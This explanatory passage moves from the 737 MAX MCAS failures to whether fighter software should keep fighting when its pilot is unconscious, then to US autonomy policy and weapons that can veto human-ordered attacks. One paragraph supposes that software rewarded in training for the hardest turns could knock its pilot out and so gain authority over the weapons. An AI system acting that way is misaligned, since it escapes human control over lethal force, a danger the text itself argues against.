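Relying on one sensor was the easiest fault to avoid, because the aircraft already had a second. On the Ethiopian flight, the two vanes differed by 59 degrees. Even without a second vane, the software could have rejected a reading of 74.5 degrees as impossible in normal flight. That check would have missed the Lion Air sensor's error, which was smaller and more plausible, but comparing the two vanes would have caught it.

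Boeing also increased the authority of MCAS during development. It first intended the system for high speeds and limited each command to about 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about what the Ethiopian recorder shows for the first command. At the original limit, reaching the end of the scale would have taken nearly eight uncorrected commands instead of two.

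The FAA did not examine this power closely. According to the US transport department's inspector general, Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of the existing trim system that would act only in limited conditions (AINonline, 2020). FAA engineers focused on items they considered riskier, such as the larger engines. Boeing did not send them its formal safety assessments of MCAS until more than four years into a five-year certification.

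Repeated activation made the false reading much more dangerous. A single command would have put each aircraft out of trim, and the crew could have corrected it with the thumb switches. But each correction also reset MCAS, which allowed it to activate again. The Lion Air captain had to counter every command fully, because a few weak corrections in a row were enough for him to lose control of the aircraft.

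Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how references to the software were removed from pilot material and Boeing rejected an indicator light for it. Boeing had meant an alert for disagreeing vanes to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional display. Secrecy explains less about the second crash, because nine days after the first the FAA had ordered airlines to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and the Ethiopian crew carried out its central step.

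Boeing also relied on pilots to carry out a procedure, and its safety assessment assumed they would respond within three seconds, in line with FAA guidance. The Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, and Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumption was wrong, particularly when the commands kept repeating. The Ethiopian captain began to trim up after 14 seconds. The House committee's staff found that, years earlier, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

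Each of these faults made the others worse. A bad sensor would have mattered little if MCAS could have given only one small command, and a powerful MCAS would have been safer with reliable data. The pilots were the last protection against all of these faults, and they had to work out what was wrong while the same sensor set off alarms that gave them conflicting information.

### What Boeing changed

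The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the Ethiopian crash and cleared it to return on 18 November 2020, with these corrections:

| Fault | Correction |
|---|---|
| One sensor could trigger MCAS | The software uses both vanes and guards against a false reading from either |
| Commands repeated after each pilot correction | One command per high-angle event, and no other until the angle has returned to low |
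| Commands could add up until the elevator was too weak | MCAS stops while the pilots still have enough elevator to control the nose |
| A flight computer fault could also move the stabiliser | The two computers check each other and shut down a wrong command |
| Many aircraft showed no alert when the vanes disagreed | The alert works on every 737 MAX |
| Crews did not know how to respond | Eight new or revised emergency procedures and more training |
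| A workshop missed a miscalibrated sensor | An independent check after each repair |

Airlines also had to test both sensors, reroute some stabiliser wiring and make a trial flight before each aircraft carried passengers again, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

The most far-reaching change was in what the FAA expected of pilots. After any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, the aircraft must now remain controllable and safe to fly even if the crew is slow to perform an emergency procedure. The new procedures and training are still useful under this rule.

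Comparing two sensors greatly reduces false commands, though by less than it would if the sensors always failed independently. Suppose each vane fails on one flight in 100,000. Software that relies on one vane could then give a false command that often. If the failures were independent, both vanes would fail on the same flight only once in 10 billion flights. But ice or the same repair error could affect both. If one failure in 100 has such a shared cause, both vanes fail about once in 10 million flights, a thousand times as often.

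The comparison also makes the system unavailable more often. When two vanes disagree, the software can't determine which is right, so the safe response is to do nothing. In this example that happens on about two flights in 100,000. A 737 MAX crew can fly without MCAS, but when a fighter pilot is unconscious, only the rescue system can save the aircraft. A rescue system therefore has more reason to carry a third sensor, so that the software can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two.

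Limiting MCAS's authority protects against errors that comparing the two vanes misses. If both vanes show the same wrong angle, the revised MCAS will still push the nose down, but only once, and the pilots will be able to pull the nose back up. This safeguard suits a handling aid better than a rescue system such as Auto GCAS, which has to pull hard enough to clear a mountain.

### The version on the KC-46 tanker

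The US Air Force's KC-46, a refuelling tanker based on the Boeing 767, has its own MCAS. It compensates for changes in weight and balance as the tanker moves fuel between its tanks and pumps it to other aircraft. After the Ethiopian crash, the Air Force explained the differences in written answers to Air Force Magazine. The tanker's system compares two sensors, whereas the original 737 MAX version used one. It also disengages when the pilot moves the stick, and the pilot's manual commands have priority.

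An Air Force procurement chief considered that last difference the most important, according to Quartz, which cited the Wall Street Journal: "when the pilot grabs the stick, the pilot is completely in control". Under this rule, the Lion Air captain could have ended the first command by pulling on the column, without having heard of MCAS or found a switch.

The Air Force also said it had seen no unexpected activations on the KC-46 in testing. This is weak evidence of safety, because sensor failures are rare and a test programme may not include one. At the time, the service was still waiting for Boeing's review of the 737 MAX and was defending an aircraft it had just begun to receive. The comparison shows that Boeing knew how to build an MCAS with two sensors and a simple way for the pilot to override it. But Boeing may not have been able to copy the tanker's system unchanged, because the 737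 MAX version had to work while the pilot was pulling back on the control column.

### Making an override easy to cancel

MCAS was designed to counteract a nose-up pull near a high angle of attack, whatever the pilot's reasons for pulling. When the angle reading was false, the pilots were right to pull up, but the software still overrode them. MCAS never took over the whole aircraft and was not built for unconscious pilots, but a full takeover system meant for impaired pilots could override a competent one in the same way if its trigger were wrong.

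In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) conclude from the two crashes that users must always be able to take full control because they are responsible for the outcome. They rank a takeover as the most assertive thing a machine can do to its user. They developed their rules from a review of 120 articles and feedback from practitioners, and they acknowledge that the rules still need practical testing. The rule on full control is sound for a crew like Lion Air's, but it offers less to a pilot who has passed out or one who is awake and certain of something false.

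If any pull on the column switches off the protection, a disoriented pilot can cancel a correct override as easily as a competent pilot can cancel a mistaken one. Suppose an aircraft is close to a stall, but the pilot believes it is diving and pulls back. The pull removes the protection just when the aircraft needs it. The force on the column does not distinguish the two cases, because a frightened pilot may pull with 90 pounds whether the danger is real or imagined.

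Requiring a separate, deliberate action, such as pressing the F-16's paddle switch, filters out some of these mistakes. The 737 MAX also required a deliberate action, but its design was much worse because the crew first had to recognise the fault as a runaway stabiliser, and the switches that stopped MCAS also cut off the electric trim they needed to undo its effects. A good cancel switch should be within reach of the hand already flying the aircraft and should stop only the machine's commands.

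Designers could also make the difficulty of cancelling depend on the quality of the data. If independent sensors agree that the aircraft is in danger, the system can reasonably ignore a brief or confused movement by the pilot, but if they disagree, any firm movement should end the override. The system could also treat persistent resistance as evidence that the override is wrong. A single pull may be a startled reaction, but a pilot who makes 20 consistent corrections over several minutes is probably responding to something real. Waiting for repeated corrections works only when there is enough time, as there was over the Java Sea. Auto GCAS acts so late that the pilot may have only one chance to cancel it.

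## If the pilot passes out in combat: may the aircraft fight on?

An unconscious pilot cannot cancel a machine's override. Over enemy territory, a pull-up may not save the aircraft, because someone may be shooting at it. In 2022, the Spanish fighter pilot Rafael Ichaso asked in the journal of the NATO-affiliated Joint Air Power Competence Centre whether the software should then use the weapons by itself.

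Software does not pass out, and Ichaso points out that the only way to gain an advantage over an opponent may be a turn that makes the pilot lose consciousness. Fighters normally fly in groups of two or four, and he asks who should lead the formation if software is flying some of them, perhaps with unconscious pilots aboard: the software or a pilot who is still awake. The other crews would also have to learn what had happened, by voice, datalink or both. Even when the pilot is awake, the chance to shoot can pass while the aircraft waits for a human to fire.

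Ichaso leaves most of these questions open, but he expects software to remain an assistant for now. He finds it hard to imagine a human managing an air battle as a passenger while the software flies into a firing position and either hands over control of the weapons or fires them without permission.

### What fighter software can already do

American researchers have let software fly a real fighter in mock dogfights since 2023. They use the X-62A VISTA, the modified two-seat F-16 that also flew with the safety-margin software in 2024. The dogfights are part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Under its plan, the software flies the aircraft while the pilot decides how to fight, which targets to attack and which weapon to use. If the pilot passes out, nobody in the cockpit can make those decisions.

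In a simulated tournament before the flights, the best program beat a human fighter pilot in every engagement. Ichaso cautions that the program received accurate data on its opponent's flight, which a real pilot has to infer, and that it needed a rack of computers and servers with more computing power than could fit in a fighter at the time.

The work then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A. According to Lockheed Martin (2024), engineers took less than a year to install its first AI agents, change more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and stage the first dogfight between an AI and a human. El Cronista adds that the human flew an F-16 within visual range, and that researchers test the software under controlled conditions with safety systems. A safeguard that relies on someone in the cockpit to take back the controls would fail in Ichaso's scenario.

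In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an AI agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the same aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*. Two months later the Air Force tested whether an agent could work from real sensor data instead of simulated data. A pod under the X-62A tracked a T-38 jet by its heat and sent the data to the agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept the T-38. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights.

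The company does not report how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. The testers also provided the target, and the agent did not have to work out whether the T-38 was hostile. Neither Lockheed Martin nor DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) mentions the release of a weapon. DefenseScoop describes a parallel experiment with safety constraints meant to stop an autonomous agent from exceeding limits set by its operator. Such limits could matter a good deal here, because a pilot could set them while awake and they would still apply after the pilot passed out.

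### One unconscious pilot and five responses

Suppose a pilot over hostile territory has fired a missile at an enemy fighter 30 kilometres away. The missile needs updates from the pilot's radar until its own seeker can find the target. A second enemy fires at the pilot, who turns hard to escape and goes limp. The sensors indicate G-LOC. A wingman is a few kilometres away, and the radar shows another aircraft that nobody has identified.

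The pilot will probably recover soon. In Whinnery's timetable, the average pilot is unconscious or confused for 24 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 450 knots covers about 5.5 kilometres. If the 56 seconds of poor performance cited by Chan and colleagues is more accurate, the pilot is impaired for a little over a minute in total, and the aircraft covers about 15 kilometres. A wound or a lack of oxygen could impair the pilot for much longer.

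The mildest response is to ease the turn, roll upright and level off at a safe height. The case for it rests on the pilot's wish to survive and decision to fly with the system switched on. It should also wake the pilot sooner, as the centrifuge data suggest. But levelling off is much less safe in combat than in training, because an aircraft flying straight and level is an easy target. If the sensors are wrong and the pilot is awake, the software could end a defensive turn with a missile on the way, and the pilot may not have the second or two it takes to cancel the takeover.

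The aircraft could instead leave the area. It would need a route and a destination, entered before take-off by the pilot or the mission planners, and a commander would have to accept that it may abandon the mission. A false alarm would leave the wingman or the troops below without support until the pilot cancels and turns back, though the harm is usually reversible. Leaving makes most sense when the impairment is likely to last, as with a damaged oxygen supply, and least sense for G-LOC, because the pilot may wake before the aircraft gets far.

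Evading the missile is harder. The software would release decoys and turn, using permission that the pilot or commander gave in advance. Nobody has to decide to harm anyone, but the turn may keep the pilot unconscious for longer, so the software would have to weigh the missile threat against the pilot's recovery. If the software mistakes an alert pilot for an unconscious one and pulls hard without warning, the pilot may pass out because they have not tensed for the turn. The aircraft could also hit the wingman or use up decoys that the pilot needs a minute later.

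If a missile is already in flight, the pilot has chosen the target and fired, and the software only has to keep the radar on the target. A missile averaging 1,000 metres a second takes 30 seconds to reach a target 30 kilometres away. An airliner at 250 metres a second flies 7.5 kilometres in that time, so a shot that was safe at launch may not be safe at impact. An alert pilot could notice the danger and break off the attack.

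A false alarm usually does little harm here, because the pilot wanted the missile guided anyway. But a pilot may have turned away on purpose after recognising the target as friendly. If the software treats that turn as a sign of unconsciousness and keeps guiding the missile, it overrides the one decision that could have prevented the death. It should therefore treat a deliberate break in guidance as an order to stop. Cutting the updates is not always safe, though, because some missiles will then search for a target with their own seeker.

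Finally, the software could choose the unidentified aircraft as a new target and attack it. No human has made a decision about that aircraft, although a commander may have issued general rules on whom the pilot may attack. If the pilot is awake, the software may kill people whom the pilot had chosen not to shoot. Even a perfect detector of unconsciousness would not solve this, because the pilot's condition gives no information about who is in the other aircraft.

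### How sure the sensors would have to be

The 99 percent detector in the earlier example produced about ten wrong takeovers for each right one. At that ratio, takeovers are worthwhile only if the benefit of a right one is more than ten times the harm of a wrong one. A brief pull-up just above the ground easily meets this test. An attack on a new target is very unlikely to meet it, because a mistaken attack may kill several people who posed no threat.

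Hard combat turns make G-LOC more common, so a larger share of takeovers would be justified. But even if the pilot were impaired in one of every 50 minutes of such flying, instead of one in 1,000, about one in three of the same detector's takeovers would take control from a healthy pilot in the middle of a fight. The real detectors tested in centrifuges are far less accurate than this hypothetical one.

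### Turns that would knock the pilot out

Ichaso's other question is about software that itself makes the pilot pass out. Turning hard enough to do that could give the aircraft a large advantage. At a constant 450 knots, an aircraft in a level 5 g turn changes direction by about 12 degrees a second, compared with about 22 at 9 g. After eight seconds, the aircraft in the 9 g turn has nearly reversed direction, while the other has turned little more than 90 degrees. Trained pilots can stay awake at 9 g for a while if they are ready for it, but a turn that the software starts may catch them unprepared.

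The first rule of Auto GCAS, "do no harm", forbids a manoeuvre that exceeds the pilot's limits. An exception is reasonable when a missile is seconds away, because passing out is better than being hit, and most pilots would presumably agree to it before the flight. But a turn that only improves the aircraft's chance of a kill exposes the pilot to harm for the sake of the mission, so the pilot should at least have chosen that setting beforehand.

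The danger grows if software that controls the aircraft's turns may also fire when the pilot is unconscious. It could then make the pilot pass out and so gain authority over the weapons, without any fault or malice, because the hardest turn scored best in training. Designers should not give the same software both powers.

### How American policy would classify each response

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 version. It covers armed aircraft with a crew on board as well as drones. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects its own targets but lets an operator stop the attack before it does unacceptable damage.

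| Response | Likely treatment under the 2023 Directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Level off | Flight control, no target engaged | No |
| Leave the area | Flight control, no target engaged | No |
| Release decoys and evade | Mostly flight control; jamming may count as non-lethal, non-kinetic force | No |
| Guide a missile already fired | Semi-autonomous | No, if the system has no autonomous mode |
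| Choose and attack a new target | Autonomous | Yes |

The Directive does not ban the attack on a new target. Before formal development, the system would need approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It would need a second review before the armed forces could field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers must check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

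The review would still apply if an air force called the attack mode an emergency function. It covers systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, as well as modifications of existing weapons. A fighter that needed its pilot's approval for every shot, but could fire without it once the pilot passed out, would have an autonomous mode.

The deputy defense secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, would require the defense secretary to give notice of such waivers.

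The Directive also exempts operator-supervised systems from the senior review if they protect a crewed platform by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, and if their targets are objects rather than people. A fighter that automatically shot down the incoming missile would seem to qualify as long as someone was supervising it. The unconscious pilot can't, but the exemption could still apply if a wingman or a controller on the ground were able to stop the interception. It would be hard to justify for a weapon designed specifically to work when nobody could stop it.

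The least obvious case is one in which the pilot selected the second enemy as a target but passed out before firing. The Directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets it engages. A literal reading would allow the software to fire at the selected aircraft without a senior review, even with the pilot unconscious, because the policy classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by the pilot's state at the moment of firing.

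The pilot's selection of a target may not remain valid if the facts behind it change, such as who the target is, what it is doing and who else is near it. Software can check some of these facts, for example whether it has tracked the same aircraft without interruption. It cannot easily tell whether the enemy has given up the fight or whether the pilot was having second thoughts. Letting the selection stand for only a few seconds, and cancelling the attack if the track breaks, would at least stop the aircraft from attacking on an old decision in a new situation.

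The question is harder when the operator has selected a group of targets. Under the Directive, an operator may select "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" but not every aircraft of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Aircraft scatter much faster than tanks, so a pilot's selection of four enemy fighters might be out of date before the pilot woke up.

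### What counts as enough human judgment

All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Directive does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 version of the Directive for not clarifying it.

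The vagueness matters here because the phrase covers commanders as well as operators. A supporter of fighting on could argue that the commander had exercised enough judgment before take-off by limiting the attack to certain kinds of aircraft in a set area at a set hour. Reviewers might accept this argument where there are no civilian or friendly aircraft. It is weak in a crowded sky, where the commander could not have known which aircraft would be near when the pilot passed out.

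Other parts of the Directive also weigh against letting the aircraft fight on. Operators must have clear feedback on what the weapon is doing and a clear way to deactivate its functions. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the Directive incorporates, also call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An unconscious pilot can't use the feedback or the switch. A pilot who wakes up halfway through an attack would need to understand what is happening within seconds, while still confused.

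### When the operator stops responding

A lost radio link is a drone's nearest equivalent to an unconscious pilot. The 2023 Directive has no separate rule for this case. It lists degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires designers to keep the probability and consequences of failures low. A more useful, general rule requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

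An unconscious pilot cannot give further input, so if the missile's target flew towards an airliner, the software would have to break off the attack, provided the missile still accepted commands. The rule does not stop an attack that is going to plan, which fits the view that the pilot's original decision covers the missile in flight.

The same difference between finishing an attack and starting one already exists in weapons that lose their data link. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that crashes into its target, could keep pursuing a target the operator had selected after losing the connection. The Turkish Kargu-2 is more controversial. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its possible use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully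 autonomous. Its manufacturer disputes this.

The comparison with a radio link is limited because a drone can detect directly that no signal is arriving, whatever the cause, while a fighter has to infer that its pilot is unconscious. A pilot who is holding still to aim, or has decided not to fire, may produce the same readings. A lack of pilot input is therefore weaker evidence than a lack of radio signal, and software should do less in response to it.

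### Changes and disputes in 2026

The Directive's 2023 wording may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI. It gives the defense secretary 90 days to update the Directive and requires a review every year. That put the deadline in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted. The update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026).

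Any new version raises the question of what counts as the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, whichever aircraft or missile delivers the force. On that view, reviewers would have to examine the agent that takes over from the pilot as well as the fighter that carries it.

The memorandum followed a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which Just Security reports was partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Small Wars Journal describes a narrower condition for ending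 contracts, a "repeated pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the policy, and adds that contracts must stop vendors from disabling critical systems without federal approval. Under either account, a supplier would have little power to insist that its software never fire while the pilot is unconscious, so any such limit would have to come from the government.

Military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The guidance anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and warns that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the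 loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. An aircraft that attacked a new target while its pilot was unconscious would contradict that statement, unless someone elsewhere had approved the attack.

In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach a first working stage by October 2027. Oversight has moved more slowly. The Directive requires AI in weapons to follow the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, but government auditors found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were unfinished in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its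 ten posts that February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved its own rules.

### The military argument for fighting on

An aircraft that stops fighting when its pilot faints is easy to shoot down, and the pilot dies with it. An enemy who knew this could force hard turns and then wait for the aircraft to level off. The wingman may also depend on the aircraft's missiles. Ichaso concedes that a human and an AI together may be inferior to an opponent's unrestricted AI. A side whose software must stop shooting when the pilot faints could lose to one whose software keeps shooting.

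This is a good argument for evasion but a much weaker one for choosing new targets. Most of the danger comes from flying predictably, which software can avoid without attacking anyone, and G-LOC usually passes within a minute or so. The argument that software must fire because humans are too slow also has little to do with unconsciousness, since it applies equally to an alert pilot and to a drone. An air force that believes this argument should present it openly to the reviewers as a case for autonomous weapons, not introduce it through a system it describes as a way to rescue pilots.

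Self-defence is the difficult exception, because evasion may fail and shooting at the attacker may be the pilot's only chance of survival. The case for firing is then fairly strong if the pilot had already selected that attacker, or if sensors show that it has just launched a missile at the aircraft. It still depends on correct identification, which the April tests did not examine. If the radar matched the missile to the wrong aircraft, the machine would shoot at someone who had not fired.

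Letting a human who is still awake decide whether the aircraft may fire is better than having it attack or surrender automatically. The aircraft could fly and evade by itself while the wingman, or a controller who can see the same radar picture, makes that decision. This also suggests an answer to Ichaso's question about formations. Leadership should pass to a conscious pilot, in an order the crews agree before take-off, because a pilot who has passed out can no longer answer for the aircraft's part in the fight.

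The wingman who approves the software's proposals is probably fighting too, and may approve them without checking them properly. The message to the formation should report that the software is flying, but describe the pilot's incapacitation only as suspected, because Garmin Autoland wrongly announced that a pilot over Colorado was incapacitated. The message should also go over a protected link so that the enemy doesn't learn which aircraft has an unconscious pilot. If jamming cuts that link too, nobody can approve a new target, so the software should keep evading and hold its fire.

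## Weapons that refuse an attack ordered by a human

A weapon could also stop an attack that a human has ordered. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose building this ability into guided weapons. Software would look for a few kinds of protected people and objects, such as a soldier with raised hands or a vehicle with a red cross, and stop the attack if it found one. They call this minimally-just AI, or MinAI. Scholz was chief scientist of an Australian defence research centre, and Galliott led a university group on values in defence technology.

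A person still selects the target and orders the strike, so the machine can block an attack but cannot start one. It checks for protective symbols, signs of surrender and the stored locations of places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. It might also check for fighters too badly wounded to fight, who are harder to recognise. The software reacts only to protected objects that the strike's planners did not expect. If they knew about a red cross and judged the attack lawful anyway, the weapon goes ahead with the attack.

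When the software refuses an attack, the weapon abandons the order and follows what Galliott and Scholz call a "failsafe specification". A gun can refuse by not firing, but a missile in flight has to come down somewhere, so its software must divert it. Diverting it goes slightly beyond a veto because the missile may hurt someone where it lands, and planners should therefore choose an empty area for it before launch.

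### Why a power to refuse is easier to defend

Critics of autonomous weapons object that a machine would decide who dies, that it might mistake civilians for fighters, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for its errors. A weapon whose software can only refuse attacks avoids most of these problems. A human orders every attack it carries out and remains responsible for it. If the software overlooks a red cross, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software.

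*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) sets out eight possible cases, since a target is either protected or not, and the operator and the software can each be right or wrong about it. The software makes no difference in six of them. In one of the other two, it saves a protected target that the operator had mistaken for a lawful one, and in the other it stops a lawful attack. It never causes an attack that the operator did not want.

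They also cite evidence that operators need the help. An analysis of more than 2,000 civilian casualty incidents found that human error caused the vast majority. Decision-makers overlooked civilians or mistook them for fighters. American forces in Afghanistan and the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen struck hospitals that had reported their positions and displayed a red crescent.

The law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue that this freedom to hold back is essential to keeping some humanity in war. On this view, an autonomous weapon could follow every rule and still be objectionable, because it would use all the force the law allows. The argument does not count against a weapon whose software can only refuse attacks, because the operator can still spare a lawful target and the software can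 only add to the number of people spared.

Refusing an attack can still lead to deaths. If the vehicle with the red cross is carrying a bomb towards a checkpoint, the soldiers there may die because the missile turned away. But the enemy's bomb would kill them, and someone else may still be able to stop it, whereas an attacker whose missile hits an ambulance has killed the crew and can't undo it.

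### Ronald Arkin's ethical governor

About a decade before Galliott and Scholz, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his students at Georgia Tech designed a much more ambitious system, the ethical governor, for robots that choose their own targets. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out.

It uses two kinds of rules. Prohibitions, such as a ban on attacks near cultural landmarks, come mainly from the laws of war and stay in the robot's long-term memory. Obligations come from the rules of engagement (a commander's instructions on when to use force) and can change with each mission.

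When the robot proposes an attack, the governor first checks whether it has identified the target with enough certainty. It then checks the prohibitions, any one of which blocks the attack. If none applies, the attack can proceed only if at least one obligation requires the robot to fire. Finally, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least collateral damage, and blocks the attack if even that damage would be out of proportion to the target's importance.

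In a simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor permitted the attack after finding a release point that would spare both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. The researchers invented the damage figures and the limits on acceptable harm for the demonstration.

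Galliott and Scholz call this approach maximally-just AI. They object that such complicated reasoning creates more chances for fatal errors, particularly when interests conflict. The taxi example supports their point, because recognising a taxi is far easier than deciding whether attacking a convoy justifies killing the taxi's passengers, a decision MinAI leaves to a human.

### Who may override the governor

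A human can override the governor to permit an attack or to stop one, but Arkin's team made permitting one much harder. The table follows the rules in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009).

| Governor | Operator | Result | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the attack | Accepts | No attack | Nothing |
| Blocks the attack | Overrides the governor | Weapon can fire | Acknowledge each violated rule and get a second person's authorisation |
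| Permits the attack | Accepts | Weapon can fire | Nothing |
| Permits the attack | Overrides the governor | No attack | Give one command, with immediate effect |

The two people who authorise a forbidden attack should ideally be the operator and the operator's immediate superior, and neither authorisation may come from the robot. The system also reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he hoped the report to lawyers would discourage illegal attacks.

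Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise not to let humans permit a forbidden attack, so that the system can err only by not firing. The argument for allowing this override is that the governor may be wrong about the facts. With its present safeguards, though, the override would often be too slow to help soldiers under fire.

The logic behind the table also has a flaw. Arkin and colleagues use an "exclusive or", which reverses the governor's decision whenever the override is on. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator turns on the override to stop it. If an ambulance then drives up and the governor switches to blocking the attack, the override would reverse that decision too and let the weapon fire, unless the two-person rule prevented it. Separate commands for stopping and permitting an attack would remove this danger.

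### What the researchers built and tested

The governor ran only in simulation. The part that warns operators and handles overrides was partly built in 2009. In its feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and checked that the software displayed the right duties and prohibitions for two missions. The test did not show whether these warnings would change anyone's decision.

In his original report, Arkin called the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). The US Army funded it with $300,000 over three years, less than any of Arkin's previous defence grants. He told Communications of the ACM that he got little or no feedback after handing in such projects and did not know whether the military would use the system.

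MinAI's recognition software has worked on real images. Devitt and colleagues show a standard object detector finding red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies trained software to recognise surrender. It detected a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands standing away from a rifle. These are selected examples without error rates, and none shows a weapon abandoning an attack.

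Crosby reports on the trade site DroneLife that the company Athena AI has licensed its vision software for the Teal 2 military drone. The software lets the drone identify weapons, objects and body poses at night. A system that could veto an attack would need such recognition, as well as authority over the weapon and a safe way to end the attack.

### A missile detects a red cross

Suppose an operator fires a missile at a truck that appears to be carrying rockets. The missile flies at 300 metres a second, and its camera detects a red cross on the roof from 600 metres away. The software has two seconds to act, which is too little time to get a decision from the operator.

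To land 100 metres to one side in two seconds, the missile needs a constant sideways acceleration *a* of 50 metres per second squared, or about 5 g (½ × *a* × 2² = 100). If the software takes half a second to confirm a detection, only 1.5 seconds remain and the missile needs about 9 g. As with Auto GCAS, waiting for better evidence makes the manoeuvre harder.

If the truck is an ambulance, the refusal is correct. The operator may have missed the cross because many military pilots aim with infrared sensors, which may not show coloured markings. An infrared camera in the missile might not show the cross either, so the missile needs a different kind of sensor from the operator's.

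If the software has mistaken a pattern on a tarpaulin for a red cross, its refusal is an error. The operator can tell the software to expect the pattern and fire again, but a truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in a minute. The truck may reach cover or launch its rockets before the second attempt.

The enemy may also have painted a red cross on a truck full of rockets. This is perfidy, the war crime of falsely claiming legal protection to deceive an opponent. The missile turns away from the truck as it would from an ambulance, and the enemy learns that the trick works.

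The table shows how much misuse matters in 1,000 hypothetical strikes. The operator believes every target is lawful, but 10 are ambulances. The software detects 80 percent of red crosses and falsely detects one on 1 percent of unmarked vehicles.

| Result of 1,000 strikes | No misuse | Enemy paints crosses on 100 military vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances spared | 8 | 8 |
| Ambulances hit | 2 | 2 |
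| Lawful attacks stopped | 10 | 89 |

Without misuse, the software stops about as many lawful attacks as unlawful ones, and many commanders might accept that to avoid killing eight ambulance crews. Misuse raises the ratio to about 11 lawful attacks stopped for each ambulance spared. Commanders would then be tempted to switch the software off, which would leave real ambulances without its protection.

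### How an enemy could exploit the veto

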